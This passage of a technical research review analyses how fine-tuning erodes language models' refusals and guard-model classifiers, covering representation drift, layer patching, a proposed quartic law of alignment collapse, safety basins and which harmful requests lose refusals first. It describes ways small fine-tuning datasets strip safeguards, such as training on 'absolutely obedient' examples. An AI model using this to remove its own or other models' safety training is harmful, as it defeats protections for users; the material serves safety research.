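Lost refusals are easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues trained the models on 10 harmful requests paired with refusals, and the attack success rate (ASR) returned to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Making the reply start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without any training, lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama-3.1 version with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256.

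*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model's rate of safe replies on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0% after training on ten examples that present it as absolutely obedient. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the rate back to about 99%.

Both groups argue that the underlying safety knowledge must have survived. The argument works well for facts, and Zheng and colleagues tested it with invented ones. They taught a small model biographical details of 100,000 imaginary people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they began training it on new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people, and its accuracy on the other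 half returned to nearly 100%. The model couldn't have inferred one person's birthday from another's, so it must have kept the facts it seemed to have forgotten.

Refusal has no equivalent test, because the right reply to nearly every harmful request is much the same. Even base models can recognise harmful requests, so ten examples could be enough to teach a model to refuse them from scratch. A fair comparison would fine-tune a base model on the same ten examples. If its attack success rate also fell to 0%, the quick recovery would show only that refusal is easy to learn.

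Evidence from the opening phrase has the same weakness, because Qi, Panda and colleagues found that base models also rarely give harmful answers after a forced refusal phrase. The difference between the two Llama-3.1 versions is stronger evidence. The phrase worked much better in the version with more safety training, so some effect of that training probably survived the fine-tuning.

A model that refuses far too much could also have an ASR of 0%. Guo and colleagues checked the recovered models mainly with multiple-choice and yes/no exams, and most scores changed little. Such tests usually compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so they wouldn't show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests in conversation.

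Work on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen facts from a model, also shows how much the result depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that removed facts can return after training on text with the same format but about different people or things. Because that text didn't contain the removed facts, their return is good evidence that they survived, as in the test with imaginary people. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), jailbreaks and other prompts failed to recover the removed material, but further training raised the model's score on it from 0 to 78.2, close to the original 78.9.

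### Drift in guard models

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for drift, in guard models, which are classifiers that check requests before another model answers them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's LlamaGuard-3 and the open model WildGuard on 2,000 Alpaca examples.

They first found 32 directions in each original model along which its representations of harmful and harmless prompts varied most, with extra weight on the difference between the two group averages. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, and $h_0$ and $h$ are a prompt's representations before and after fine-tuning, then

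$$\text{drift} = \text{average of } \|U^\top(h-h_0)\|, \qquad \text{drift ratio} = \frac{\text{drift}}{\text{average of } \|h-h_0\|}.$$

Their separation score divides the distance between the harmful and harmless averages by the sum of the two groups' spreads. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the overall arrangement of the representations matches the original, and a perfect match scores 1. The table gives the results at the last layer, along with those for a remedy that penalises drift.

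| Guard model | Refused | Unclear reply | Drift | Separation | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 85% | 15% | 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Granite Guardian, fine-tuned | 0% | 100% | 48.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian, with remedy | 75% | 20% | 30.4 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard-3, original | 5% | 90% | 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3, fine-tuned | 15% | 75% | 46.0 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
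| LlamaGuard-3, with remedy | 25% | 65% | 38.0 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, original | 35% | 65% | 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard, fine-tuned | 5% | 90% | 17.2 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, with remedy | 20% | 80% | 17.2 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Hossain and colleagues describe Granite Guardian's result as a complete collapse of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. They suggest that guard models are fragile because these models concentrate safety in a few directions, and cite the drift ratio of 0.77. But a separation of exactly zero is suspicious, because it means the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were identical. All the measurements are consistent with the fine-tuned model's activations having become zero. In that case, the drift ratio would measure only how much of the original representation lay along the 32 directions. A numerical fault could produce zero activations,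 so the result is weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning erases recognition of harm.

The refusal rates are also unreliable. They come from a keyword search of the replies to 20 harmful prompts, and most of LlamaGuard-3's and WildGuard's replies were unclear even before fine-tuning. LlamaGuard-3's refusal rate rose after fine-tuning, but only from one of the 20 prompts to three.

WildGuard has better behavioural data, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge of its replies.

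| Test set | Original ASR | Fine-tuned | Rise in points | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 9.2% | 17.1% | 7.9 | 3.6% |
| AdvBench | 14.0% | 27.0% | 13.0 | 5.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 9.4% | 18.8% | 9.4 | 3.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 7.0% | 13.0% | 6.0 | 4.0% |
| HarmBench | 6.2% | 9.4% | 3.2 | 2.1% |

The attack success rate roughly doubled on three of the test sets and rose by half on HarmBench. But WildGuard drifted the least of the three models, and its separation score rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues attribute its loss of safety to the decision function that acts on the representations, which is the readout account.

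Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda_t \sum_\ell \bigl\|\hat F_\ell \odot U_\ell^\top(h_\ell - h_{\ell,0})\bigr\|^2.$$

The weights $\hat F_\ell$ penalize drift more in some directions than in others, and $\lambda_t$ increases when the gradients of the penalty and the task conflict. Hossain and colleagues call $\hat F_\ell$ Fisher weights, but they compute them from the average squared activation along each direction, which measures the size of the activations, not the sensitivity of the output.

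In WildGuard, the remedy reduced the attack success rate to well below its original level but left drift almost unchanged, at 17.17 compared with 17.21. A reduction in last-layer drift therefore doesn't explain why the model became safer. The study also doesn't measure how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, so they may have become more cautious in general.

Drift also appears in chat models. Asif and Amiri found that both the representations and the refusal directions moved after harmful fine-tuning. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction turns most sharply early in instruction tuning, and that a penalty on movement along it reduces the loss of safety. This suggests that drift contributes to the loss, although the penalty may also help by limiting changes to the weights in general.

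### Where the damage sits

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 100 harmful examples, then used a more thorough kind of activation patching that replaced the representations at every position in the prompt and every step of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B (layers 0 to 31), a swap at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals on AdvBench, while a swap at layer 15 raised the refusal rate to 77–91%, close to the original model's 92–96%. In the five other models, the jump came 47% to 81% of the way through the network.

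The upper half of the fine-tuned Llama could therefore still refuse when it received the original representations, even though training had changed its weights too. This is consistent with the representations having drifted by the middle of the network, and conflicts with the claim that the final layer is the main cause. Much of the conflict may come from the difference in method, since Guo and colleagues swapped only one position, while the full swap lets the original model influence every word of the reply. The training also differed, as Lee and colleagues used LoRA and harmful data, whereas Guo and colleagues trained all the weights on harmless data.

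Fine-tuning did more than shift the model along the refusal direction, at least in Llama. When Lee and colleagues added that direction back, the refusal rate reached only 37%. The same repair restored refusals to 98% in a Qwen model, but also made it refuse 66% of clearly harmless prompts.

They then repeated the harmful fine-tuning of Llama with its lower layers frozen. The table shows the first layer in each of three runs at which a swap restored at least half the refusals.

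| Frozen layers | First layer that restores refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, 29 or later |

Freezing layers 0 to 17 didn't protect refusals, which still fell to 1% or less. The frozen layers produced the same representations as before, so the damage must have moved to how the later layers use them. A swap that restores refusals at some layer therefore shows where one training run did its damage, not where refusals are permanently stored.

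Drift and readout changes can each be enough to remove most refusals. Lee and colleagues trained only the bottom four layers of six models, so the readout above them couldn't change, yet refusal rates fell to 32% or less in all six. Training only the top four layers, which leaves the representations below them unchanged, removed most refusals in five of the six. The effects on harmful content differed more. Qwen2.5-14B gave unsafe replies to 60% to 74% of harmful requests after its bottom layers were trained, but to at most 2% after its top layers were trained, even though it had almost stopped refusing explicitly.

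## Is the loss of refusals gradual or sudden?

Some models keep refusing for hundreds of fine-tuning steps, then start answering almost everything within a short stretch of training. The refusal boundary may have suddenly sped up, or it may have moved at a constant speed but not reached any harmful requests until then. The attack success rate (ASR) can't distinguish these cases because it counts only the requests that have crossed the boundary.

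### How steady motion can look sudden

Suppose a model's refusal margins on a set of harmful requests follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Fine-tuning lowers every margin by 1 per 100 steps, and the model answers a request once its margin falls below zero.

| Step | Mean margin | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 50.0% |
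| 400 | −1 | 84.1% |

The margins fall equally fast throughout, but the share answered rises by 2 percentage points in the first 100 steps and by 34 points between steps 200 and 300. If the margins have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and fall at speed $v$, the share answered after $t$ steps and its rate of increase are

$$A(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{vt-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{v}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{vt-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

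where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and $\varphi$ its density. The rate of crossing is the speed multiplied by the density of requests at the boundary. In the example, that density is 90 times higher at step 300 than at step 0.

The loss of refusals looks more sudden when the margins are less spread out. The share of requests answered takes $2.56\,\sigma/v$ steps to rise from 10% to 90%, which is 256 steps in the example but only 64 if the standard deviation is 0.25. A test set of very similar requests probably has a narrow spread, so it would make the loss look more sudden than a varied set would.

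A single reply can also switch abruptly between refusal and answer when the model always picks its likeliest next token, because a tiny change in the logits can alter which token ranks highest. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) studied similar jumps in a task unrelated to refusal, in which the right word has to outrank a near-synonym. After every gradient step, they computed a score from the model's predicted probabilities and the overlap between its token embeddings. The score jumped much like a physical system in a phase transition, such as water freezing. The jumps persisted under LoRA, which left the embeddings unchanged, so Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute them to the softmax. The LoRA result rules out a sudden change in the embeddings as the cause, but not a sudden change in the layers that LoRA alters.

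### The quartic law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the weight changes that damage refusals accelerate during fine-tuning. They start from the idea that refusals depend on a sensitive subspace, a small set of directions in weight space along which a change quickly does damage. If a model has 8 billion weights and 8 such directions, a random change to the weights would have on average a billionth of its squared length in those directions, so training on an unrelated task might seem safe.

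To measure damage, they use the average fall in the log-probability of ideal replies, $\Delta u$. If the original model already gives ideal replies with the right probabilities, $\Delta u$ has a minimum there, so its gradient is zero and the leading term is quadratic:

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, $F$ is the Fisher information, and $P$ projects onto the sensitive subspace. If the curvature along every direction in that subspace is at least $\lambda$, the loss is at least about $\tfrac12\lambda\|P\Delta\theta\|^2$.

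The next step is to work out how far training moves into the subspace. Gradient descent with very small steps follows $\theta'(t) = -g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Differentiating again gives $\theta''(t) = -H\theta'(t) = Hg$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. The Taylor expansion of the path is therefore

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3),$$

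with $g$ and $H$ taken at the starting point.

In the first-order regime, the gradient has a component of length $c$ in the sensitive subspace from the start. The drift into the subspace is then $ct$ and the loss is at least $\tfrac12\lambda c^2t^2$. In the second-order regime, the gradient starts perpendicular to the subspace, so the first term contributes nothing. But the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still bend the path into the subspace. If $PHg$ has length $\kappa$, the drift is $\kappa t^2/2$ and the loss is at least

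$$\tfrac12\lambda\left(\frac{\kappa t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda\kappa^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 4 in the first-order regime and by 16 in the second-order regime, where the quartic law applies.

Two weights, $a$ and $b$, are enough to show the effect. Both start at zero, the refusal loss is $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$, and the fine-tuning loss is $-a-\kappa ab$. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so training changes only $a$, which has no effect on refusals. Once $a$ is positive, raising $b$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss, and $b$ grows as $\kappa t^2/2$.

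Springer and colleagues state three conditions for the law, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Nearly all the curvature of the refusal loss must lie in a few directions, each with a curvature of at least $\lambda$. The initial fine-tuning gradient must be almost perpendicular to those directions, with $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. The fine-tuning path must also bend into them, with $\|F^{1/2}PHg\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

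### What the proof leaves open

The law is a lower bound for short training times. Under the three conditions, the drift, weighted by curvature, is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t - Ct^3,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature and $C$ a constant. Unless the initial gradient is exactly perpendicular, the linear term dominates at first, and the quartic law can apply only after the quadratic term has overtaken it.

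The last step of the proof has a larger gap. The quadratic formula for the refusal loss has an error of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$, which can be of order $t^3$ because the weights as a whole have moved a distance of order $t$. For small $t$, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the error can cancel the quartic growth that the law predicts. The two-weight example has no such error because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic. For a real model, the published argument makes quartic growth plausible but doesn't prove it.

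The result also depends on the assumption that the original model's refusals are ideal, meaning they can't improve. If they could, the refusal loss would also have a linear term, which raises the loss if the gradients conflict and lowers it if they agree. Springer and colleagues relax the assumption in an appendix, but the weaker version still excludes a linear term. They call the loss of safety structurally inevitable under their conditions, but it isn't inevitable in general, since Qwen3-4B gave fewer harmful replies after training on school maths problems.

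### What the experiments test

To check the first condition, Springer and colleagues computed gradients for 100 safe replies and used a random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 dimensions. They then estimated the Fisher information from the compressed gradients. Its eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the theory requires, but some of this concentration is guaranteed because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

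Guo and colleagues provide a better test because they compared refusals with answers to science questions, using 100 examples of each. In the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest eigenvalues of the weight blocks made up 49% of the total of each block's top 64 eigenvalues for refusals and 27% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. Part of the difference may come from the stock wording of refusals, which also concentrated the gradients Chen and colleagues measured. Even so, the first condition has reasonable support.

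The second experiment uses an overlap score. If $v$ is the change in a weight matrix after fine-tuning, compressed in the same way, the score is

$$\text{OS} = v^\top F v.$$

This is the quadratic formula for the refusal loss, apart from a factor of ½. Springer and colleagues compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful the fine-tuned models' replies to AdvBench were.

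| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
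| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full-weight training, the overlap score was high for the harmful requests and the two kinds of bad advice, and low for the summaries, maths problems and random Alpaca examples. It did not separate the selected Alpaca examples from the low-risk datasets. This matters because the selected examples were the only dataset with harmless content that severely damaged both models. Bad medical advice is harmful in itself, so its high score is less surprising.

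With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which the original model's Fisher information doesn't cover. They also write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but in two of the LoRA runs on Llama it went from 1.11 to 1.10.

The score is also a limited test of the theory because it grows with the square of the weight change, so a dataset that moves the weights further gets a higher score. It uses only the final weights, so it can't show how the loss grew over time. The paper and its appendices don't plot refusal loss against training time, which leaves the fourth-power growth itself untested. Springer and colleagues also didn't measure how the path bends, because that would take too much computation.

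A direct test would need to account for the warm-up at the start of many training runs, when the learning rate rises in proportion to the step number $s$. The effective training time $t$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, so it grows as $s^2$ during warm-up. First-order damage, which grows as $t^2$, would then grow as $s^4$ when plotted against steps.

An upward curve in the loss on refusals also wouldn't be enough to show that the drift is accelerating. Suppose a request's margin $m$, the log-odds of refusal, falls from 3 to −1 in steps of 1. The loss on the refusal, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, then rises by a larger amount at each step, from 0.05 to 0.13, 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31.

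### Sharp or flat?

Guo and colleagues found that sharpness dropped 100-fold after extra safety training. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, which places refusals in a region of sharp curvature.

Measured Fisher information may drop because the prediction gap shrinks as a model becomes certain to refuse. When the probability of refusal rises from 90% to 99%, the square of the gap falls 100-fold, and the measured Fisher information falls with it, even if changes to the weights still move the margin just as easily. The drop therefore doesn't show that safety training made the margin harder to move.

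The gap also widens again as the margin falls, so low curvature at the start gives little protection later. At a margin of 7, the loss on a refusal is 0.001 and almost flat. At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 and rising quickly. The quartic law could still hold with a small $\lambda$. A 100-fold reduction in $\lambda$ would delay a given loss by a factor of only $100^{1/4}$, or about 3.2. But the weights would then have to move further before the damage became noticeable, and the local approximation might no longer be accurate that far out.

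### The safety basin

Before the quartic law, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described a flat region with a steep edge in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They added random changes to the weights of four open chat models and measured what share of 80 AdvBench requests each model failed to refuse. Small changes had almost no effect, but beyond a certain size, refusals disappeared in what looked like a single step. Scores on maths, history and policy questions declined gradually from the start. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin.

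They also saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through 100 harmful examples and plotted the checkpoints by their position between the original and final weights. They found that training moved Llama-2-7B-Chat out of the basin. The plot shows progress towards an unsafe endpoint, but not whether the drift into sensitive directions accelerated during training.

The difference between refusals and exam scores could come from where each starts. A safety-trained model refuses nearly all the test requests, so most of its refusal margins are well above zero. On an exam, the same model gets many questions wrong and is unsure of others, so many margins are close to zero. Suppose the margins in both cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and every margin falls by 1. If the mean refusal margin starts at 3, refusals drop by only 2 percentage points. If the mean exam margin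 starts at 0.5, correct answers drop from 69% to 31%. Peng and colleagues didn't measure margins, so their results don't show whether the basin is specific to safety or would be expected for any skill that a model performs almost perfectly.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) says that capability loss is typically gradual and recoverable, while safety loss can be sudden and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" may fairly describe the behaviour, but lost refusals are also easy to recover, as Guo and colleagues showed with ten training examples.

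A model's ability to stay safe under large random weight changes offers little protection against fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 out of 1 on AdvBench under random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.003$ per weight. Across 7 billion weights, such noise typically has a total length of about 250. The researchers use this result to derive a minimum level of safety after fine-tuning, which depends on how far the weights have moved.

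The guarantee is useful only for weight changes much shorter than the noise. By a general theorem about averages over Gaussian noise, if the average score is 0.9, shifting the weights by a distance $D$ in any direction leaves it at no less than $\Phi(1.28 - D/\sigma)$. This lower bound falls to one half at $D = 0.004$. Random noise can be much longer without lowering the score as far because almost none of it lies in any particular direction, whereas training can push the weights the same way at every step.

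Peng and colleagues suggest that the average depth of the basin predicts how well refusals survive fine-tuning. Llama-2 had a deeper basin than Vicuna, scoring 85.3 out of 100 compared with 73.3. But after training on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. Such a small difference between only two models is weak evidence for the prediction.

### What happens between checkpoints

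Measurements taken during training give more direct evidence, and they show that refusals can disappear very quickly when the data is harmful. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with LoRA on a mixture of harmful examples and dialogue summaries, and tracked the most likely first word of their replies to harmful requests. At the start, this word was "I", as in "I cannot", for every request in both Llama models and for about 85% of requests in Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and within 20 to 25 in Llama-2-7B.

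Hu and colleagues also tracked the difference between the logits of the two words, a simple refusal margin. This margin began falling at about the same time as the ASR began rising. If the margins had started high and fallen steadily, we would expect them to begin falling before the ASR rose, though in such short runs the delay might last only a few steps.

This looks like the first-order regime. Hu and colleagues scored each training example by how much one step on it, taken from the original weights, would lower the margin. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B without the highest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% instead of 98%. For harmful data, the initial gradient is therefore enough to identify the examples that will do most to weaken refusals.

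Slower runs make it easier to see progress that doesn't yet show in the model's replies. *Panacea* (2025) describes a run in which 10% of the data was harmful. The model's loss on harmful answers fell from the beginning, but the harmfulness of its replies barely changed until the last few hundred steps, when it rose sharply. Steady movement towards a threshold would produce this pattern, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because the loss covers whole answers and can fall while the model is still just as likely to open with a refusal.

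*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* has the most detailed curves for harmless data. The researchers trained three models with LoRA on 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca, for ten passes at a low learning rate. They measured how far the weights had moved along a "danger direction", the change in weights produced by training the same model on harmful examples. They used a reward model to score the safety of the replies.

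During training on Dolly, Qwen3-8B's weights quickly moved 6 units along the danger direction, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score fell from 4 to below 1. A similar pattern appeared with more training data. After 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B had moved about 8 units and scored 3.8. After 50,000, it had moved about 12 units and scored −0.3.

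These results favour a threshold over accelerating drift, because the weights moved fastest when the damage was smallest. They don't refute the quartic law, since the danger direction may differ from the sensitive subspace and the law applies only to short times. The danger direction may also partly reflect the training method, because the researchers obtained it by training the model to imitate replies, as they did with the harmless data. They used preference tuning to obtain the corresponding "safety direction", along which the weights hardly moved.

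Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B lost safety in two phases, with a late collapse, on both datasets. Llama-3.1-8B followed this pattern only on Dolly, and its safety fell more evenly on Alpaca. A wider spread of margins or a lower starting point could explain the more even decline, but the safety score doesn't measure either.

One result from the same experiments does support the idea that measurements at the starting point can mislead. The researchers ranked Dolly examples by how strongly their gradients pointed in the danger direction rather than the safety direction, then trained Qwen3-8B on the 1,000 ranked riskiest. The ASR was 71.3% when they computed the gradients at weights where safety was already sensitive to small changes, and 38.4% when they computed them at less sensitive weights. Which harmless examples appear dangerous therefore depends on where along the path we compute their gradients.

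## Which requests change sides first?

The attack success rate measures how many harmful requests have crossed the refusal boundary, but not which crossed first. The requests nearest the boundary would cross first if every request's margin fell at the same speed. But training on a particular dataset probably lowers some margins faster than others, so a request that starts further away can cross before a nearer one.

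### Crossing time

Suppose request $i$ has a refusal margin of $m_i$ before fine-tuning, and each training step lowers it by $r_i$. If that rate stays constant, the margin reaches zero after

$$T_i = \frac{m_i}{r_i}$$

steps, which is the request's crossing time. A margin of 1 that falls by 0.1 per step takes 10 steps to reach zero, while a margin of 3 that falls by 0.6 takes only 5. If the margin rises, the request never crosses.

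To first order, dividing a request's distance to the boundary by the speed at which the boundary approaches gives the same crossing time as dividing its margin by the rate at which the margin shrinks. Distance is the margin divided by the slope, and speed is the margin's rate of shrinkage divided by the same slope, so the slope cancels. We can therefore estimate crossing times from margins without knowing any distances.

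The rate depends on how strongly the request is coupled to the fine-tuning data. The earlier formula for how a training step changes a margin, with its sign reversed and $\bar g$ now the average gradient of the fine-tuning loss, gives

$$r_i \approx \eta\,(g_{a,i} - g_{r,i})\cdot\bar g.$$

The crossing order therefore depends on both the starting margins and the training data, as in this invented example with two datasets.

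| Request | Starting margin | Fall per step, dataset 1 | Crosses at step | Fall per step, dataset 2 | Crosses at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | −0.05 | Never | 0.2 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.2 | 15 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 20 |

Fine-tuning on Dataset 2 lowers every request's margin equally, so requests cross the boundary in order of their starting margins, smallest first. Fine-tuning on Dataset 1 moves C across the boundary before A and moves B away from it.

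The order in which requests change sides is easier to predict than when each one does. Suppose request $i$ has margin $m_i - c_i f(t)$ at time $t$, where $m_i$ is its starting margin, $c_i$ is a constant for that request, and $f$ is any increasing function that starts at zero. The request crosses when $f(t) = m_i/c_i$, so requests cross in increasing order of $m_i/c_i$ whether the movement is steady or accelerates. The order can change only if the margins of different requests speed up or slow down at different times.

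The starting margins matter more when they vary more widely relative to the rates. Taking logarithms gives $\log T_i = \log m_i - \log r_i$. If $\log m_i$ and $\log r_i$ are uncorrelated, the correlation between $\log m_i$ and $\log T_i$ is 0.71 when their standard deviations are equal, and 0.45 when the standard deviation of $\log r_i$ is twice that of $\log m_i$.

### Do starting margins predict the order?

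No published study appears to have recorded each request's margin before fine-tuning and then checked which requests cross first. Chen and colleagues calculated a margin for each prompt in a held-out set of borderline prompts, but they reported the results as averages. The prediction that crossing order depends on margins and coupling is therefore untested for refusals, and the evidence for it comes mostly from other tasks.

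The closest evidence on starting margins comes from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026). Sheng and Lu compared older and newer versions of open models on the same questions. They tested whether the old version's confidence in its answer could predict negative flips, which are questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. The table shows the AUROC across five updates. Values above 0.5 mean that less confident answers were more likely to flip.

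| Test | Type of question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 0.74–0.84 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 0.65–0.75 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 0.54–0.68 |
| MATH | Harder maths | 0.55–0.70 |
| MBPP | Programming | 0.48–0.70 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.44–0.64 |

Multiple-choice tests are the most similar to refusal, because a single token determines the outcome. On these tests, the margin between the logits of the top two options predicted flips about as well as confidence did. If refusals behaved the same way, starting margins would order most pairs of requests correctly but still get many wrong.

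That comparison may be too optimistic. A model sometimes guesses correctly with low confidence, and its successor may guess differently, which makes low confidence look more predictive than it is. Refusals have no direct equivalent of a lucky guess. A version update can also involve far more training than fine-tuning, and some of the pairs differ in size. In a sixth comparison, between Llama 2 and the much stronger Llama 3, the AUROC on MMLU-Pro was only 0.30, which means the flips tended to be among the answers Llama 2 was most confident about. That figure is imprecise because Llama 2 gave few correct answers.

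Work on image classifiers suggests the same. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes small margins as a cause of flips, but notes that images classified with high confidence can also flip, for example when the classifier had relied on a misleading correlation.

### Does the training data change the order?

The same requests might change sides first whatever data a developer fine-tunes the model on. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, tested a similar idea on ordinary text. They fine-tuned copies of the OLMo models on 85 tasks, one task per copy, and measured how much worse each copy became at predicting about 140,000 pretraining documents.

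They arranged the results in a matrix, with a row for each task and a column for each document, and looked for simple patterns. The simplest is

$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the damage that task $i$ does to document $j$, $\alpha_i$ is how damaging the task is in general, and $\beta_j$ is how vulnerable the document is. This pattern alone explained more than half of the variation. Adding two more patterns of the same form raised the share to at least 69%.

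If fine-tuning on dataset $i$ reduced request $j$'s refusal margin $m_j$ at a constant rate $\alpha_i\beta_j$, the request would change sides at time $m_j/(\alpha_i\beta_j)$. A more damaging dataset, with a larger $\alpha_i$, would make every request cross sooner but in the same order. Three patterns explained over 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 65% in OLMo 2. Given the unexplained variation, the choice of dataset could still affect the order, perhaps more so in newer models.

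Jin and Ren also tried to predict the damage from the similarity between tasks and documents, with little success. The correlation was −0.05 for shared vocabulary, 0.06 for the dot product of the gradients, and −0.003 for the dot product of a document's gradient with the change in the weights. This last measure is essentially the first-order formula for $r_i$, applied to a loss instead of a margin. The formula did somewhat better in Chen and colleagues' tests on refusal margins, but those covered a single training step. Coupling may well determine how fast margins fall, but gradients seem to predict the result of a whole training run poorly.

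Measuring what happens to a few examples works better. For a new task, Jin and Ren measured the damage to 30 examples and inferred the rest from patterns in earlier tasks. Their predictions of which correct answers a model would lose had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 58.2 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A developer who fine-tunes many versions of one model might be able to use a similar method to predict which requests will change sides.

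The rate also depends on how much the model has to learn from the data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) replaced the answers in the Dolly and Alpaca datasets with ones written by the small Llama model they were fine-tuning. Training on these weakened refusals much less than training on the original answers. Coupling predicts this, because a model that already gives the target replies has a small prediction gap. The experiment doesn't show whether the order in which requests change sides was different.

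Wang's seminar talk *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (May 2026) covers an experiment on the opposite movement, from answered to refused. Wang trained three open models to refuse jailbreak prompts and measured how the effect depended on the distance between a test prompt and the training examples. Wang computed this distance from each model's own embeddings, after reducing their number of dimensions. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of more than 80,000. Wang picked 47 prompts with many close neighbours and 2,999 test prompts at varied distances.

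Wang's slides explain the method but don't state a result in words, so the study so far provides only an experimental design. If coupling depends on similarity, refusals should spread most to similar prompts. Relating this to the order in which prompts cross the boundary would also require each test prompt's starting margin, since a dissimilar prompt could start being refused simply because it was already close to the boundary.

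### Language, category and wording

Results are easier to find for groups of requests than for individual ones. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples from English into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models on each version and tested them on 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of the fine-tuning data.

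In two-thirds of cases, fine-tuning a model in another language increased its compliance in that language by a larger factor than fine-tuning in English increased its compliance in English. For example, fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed its compliance in English, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. We would expect this if requests are more strongly coupled to training data in their own language.

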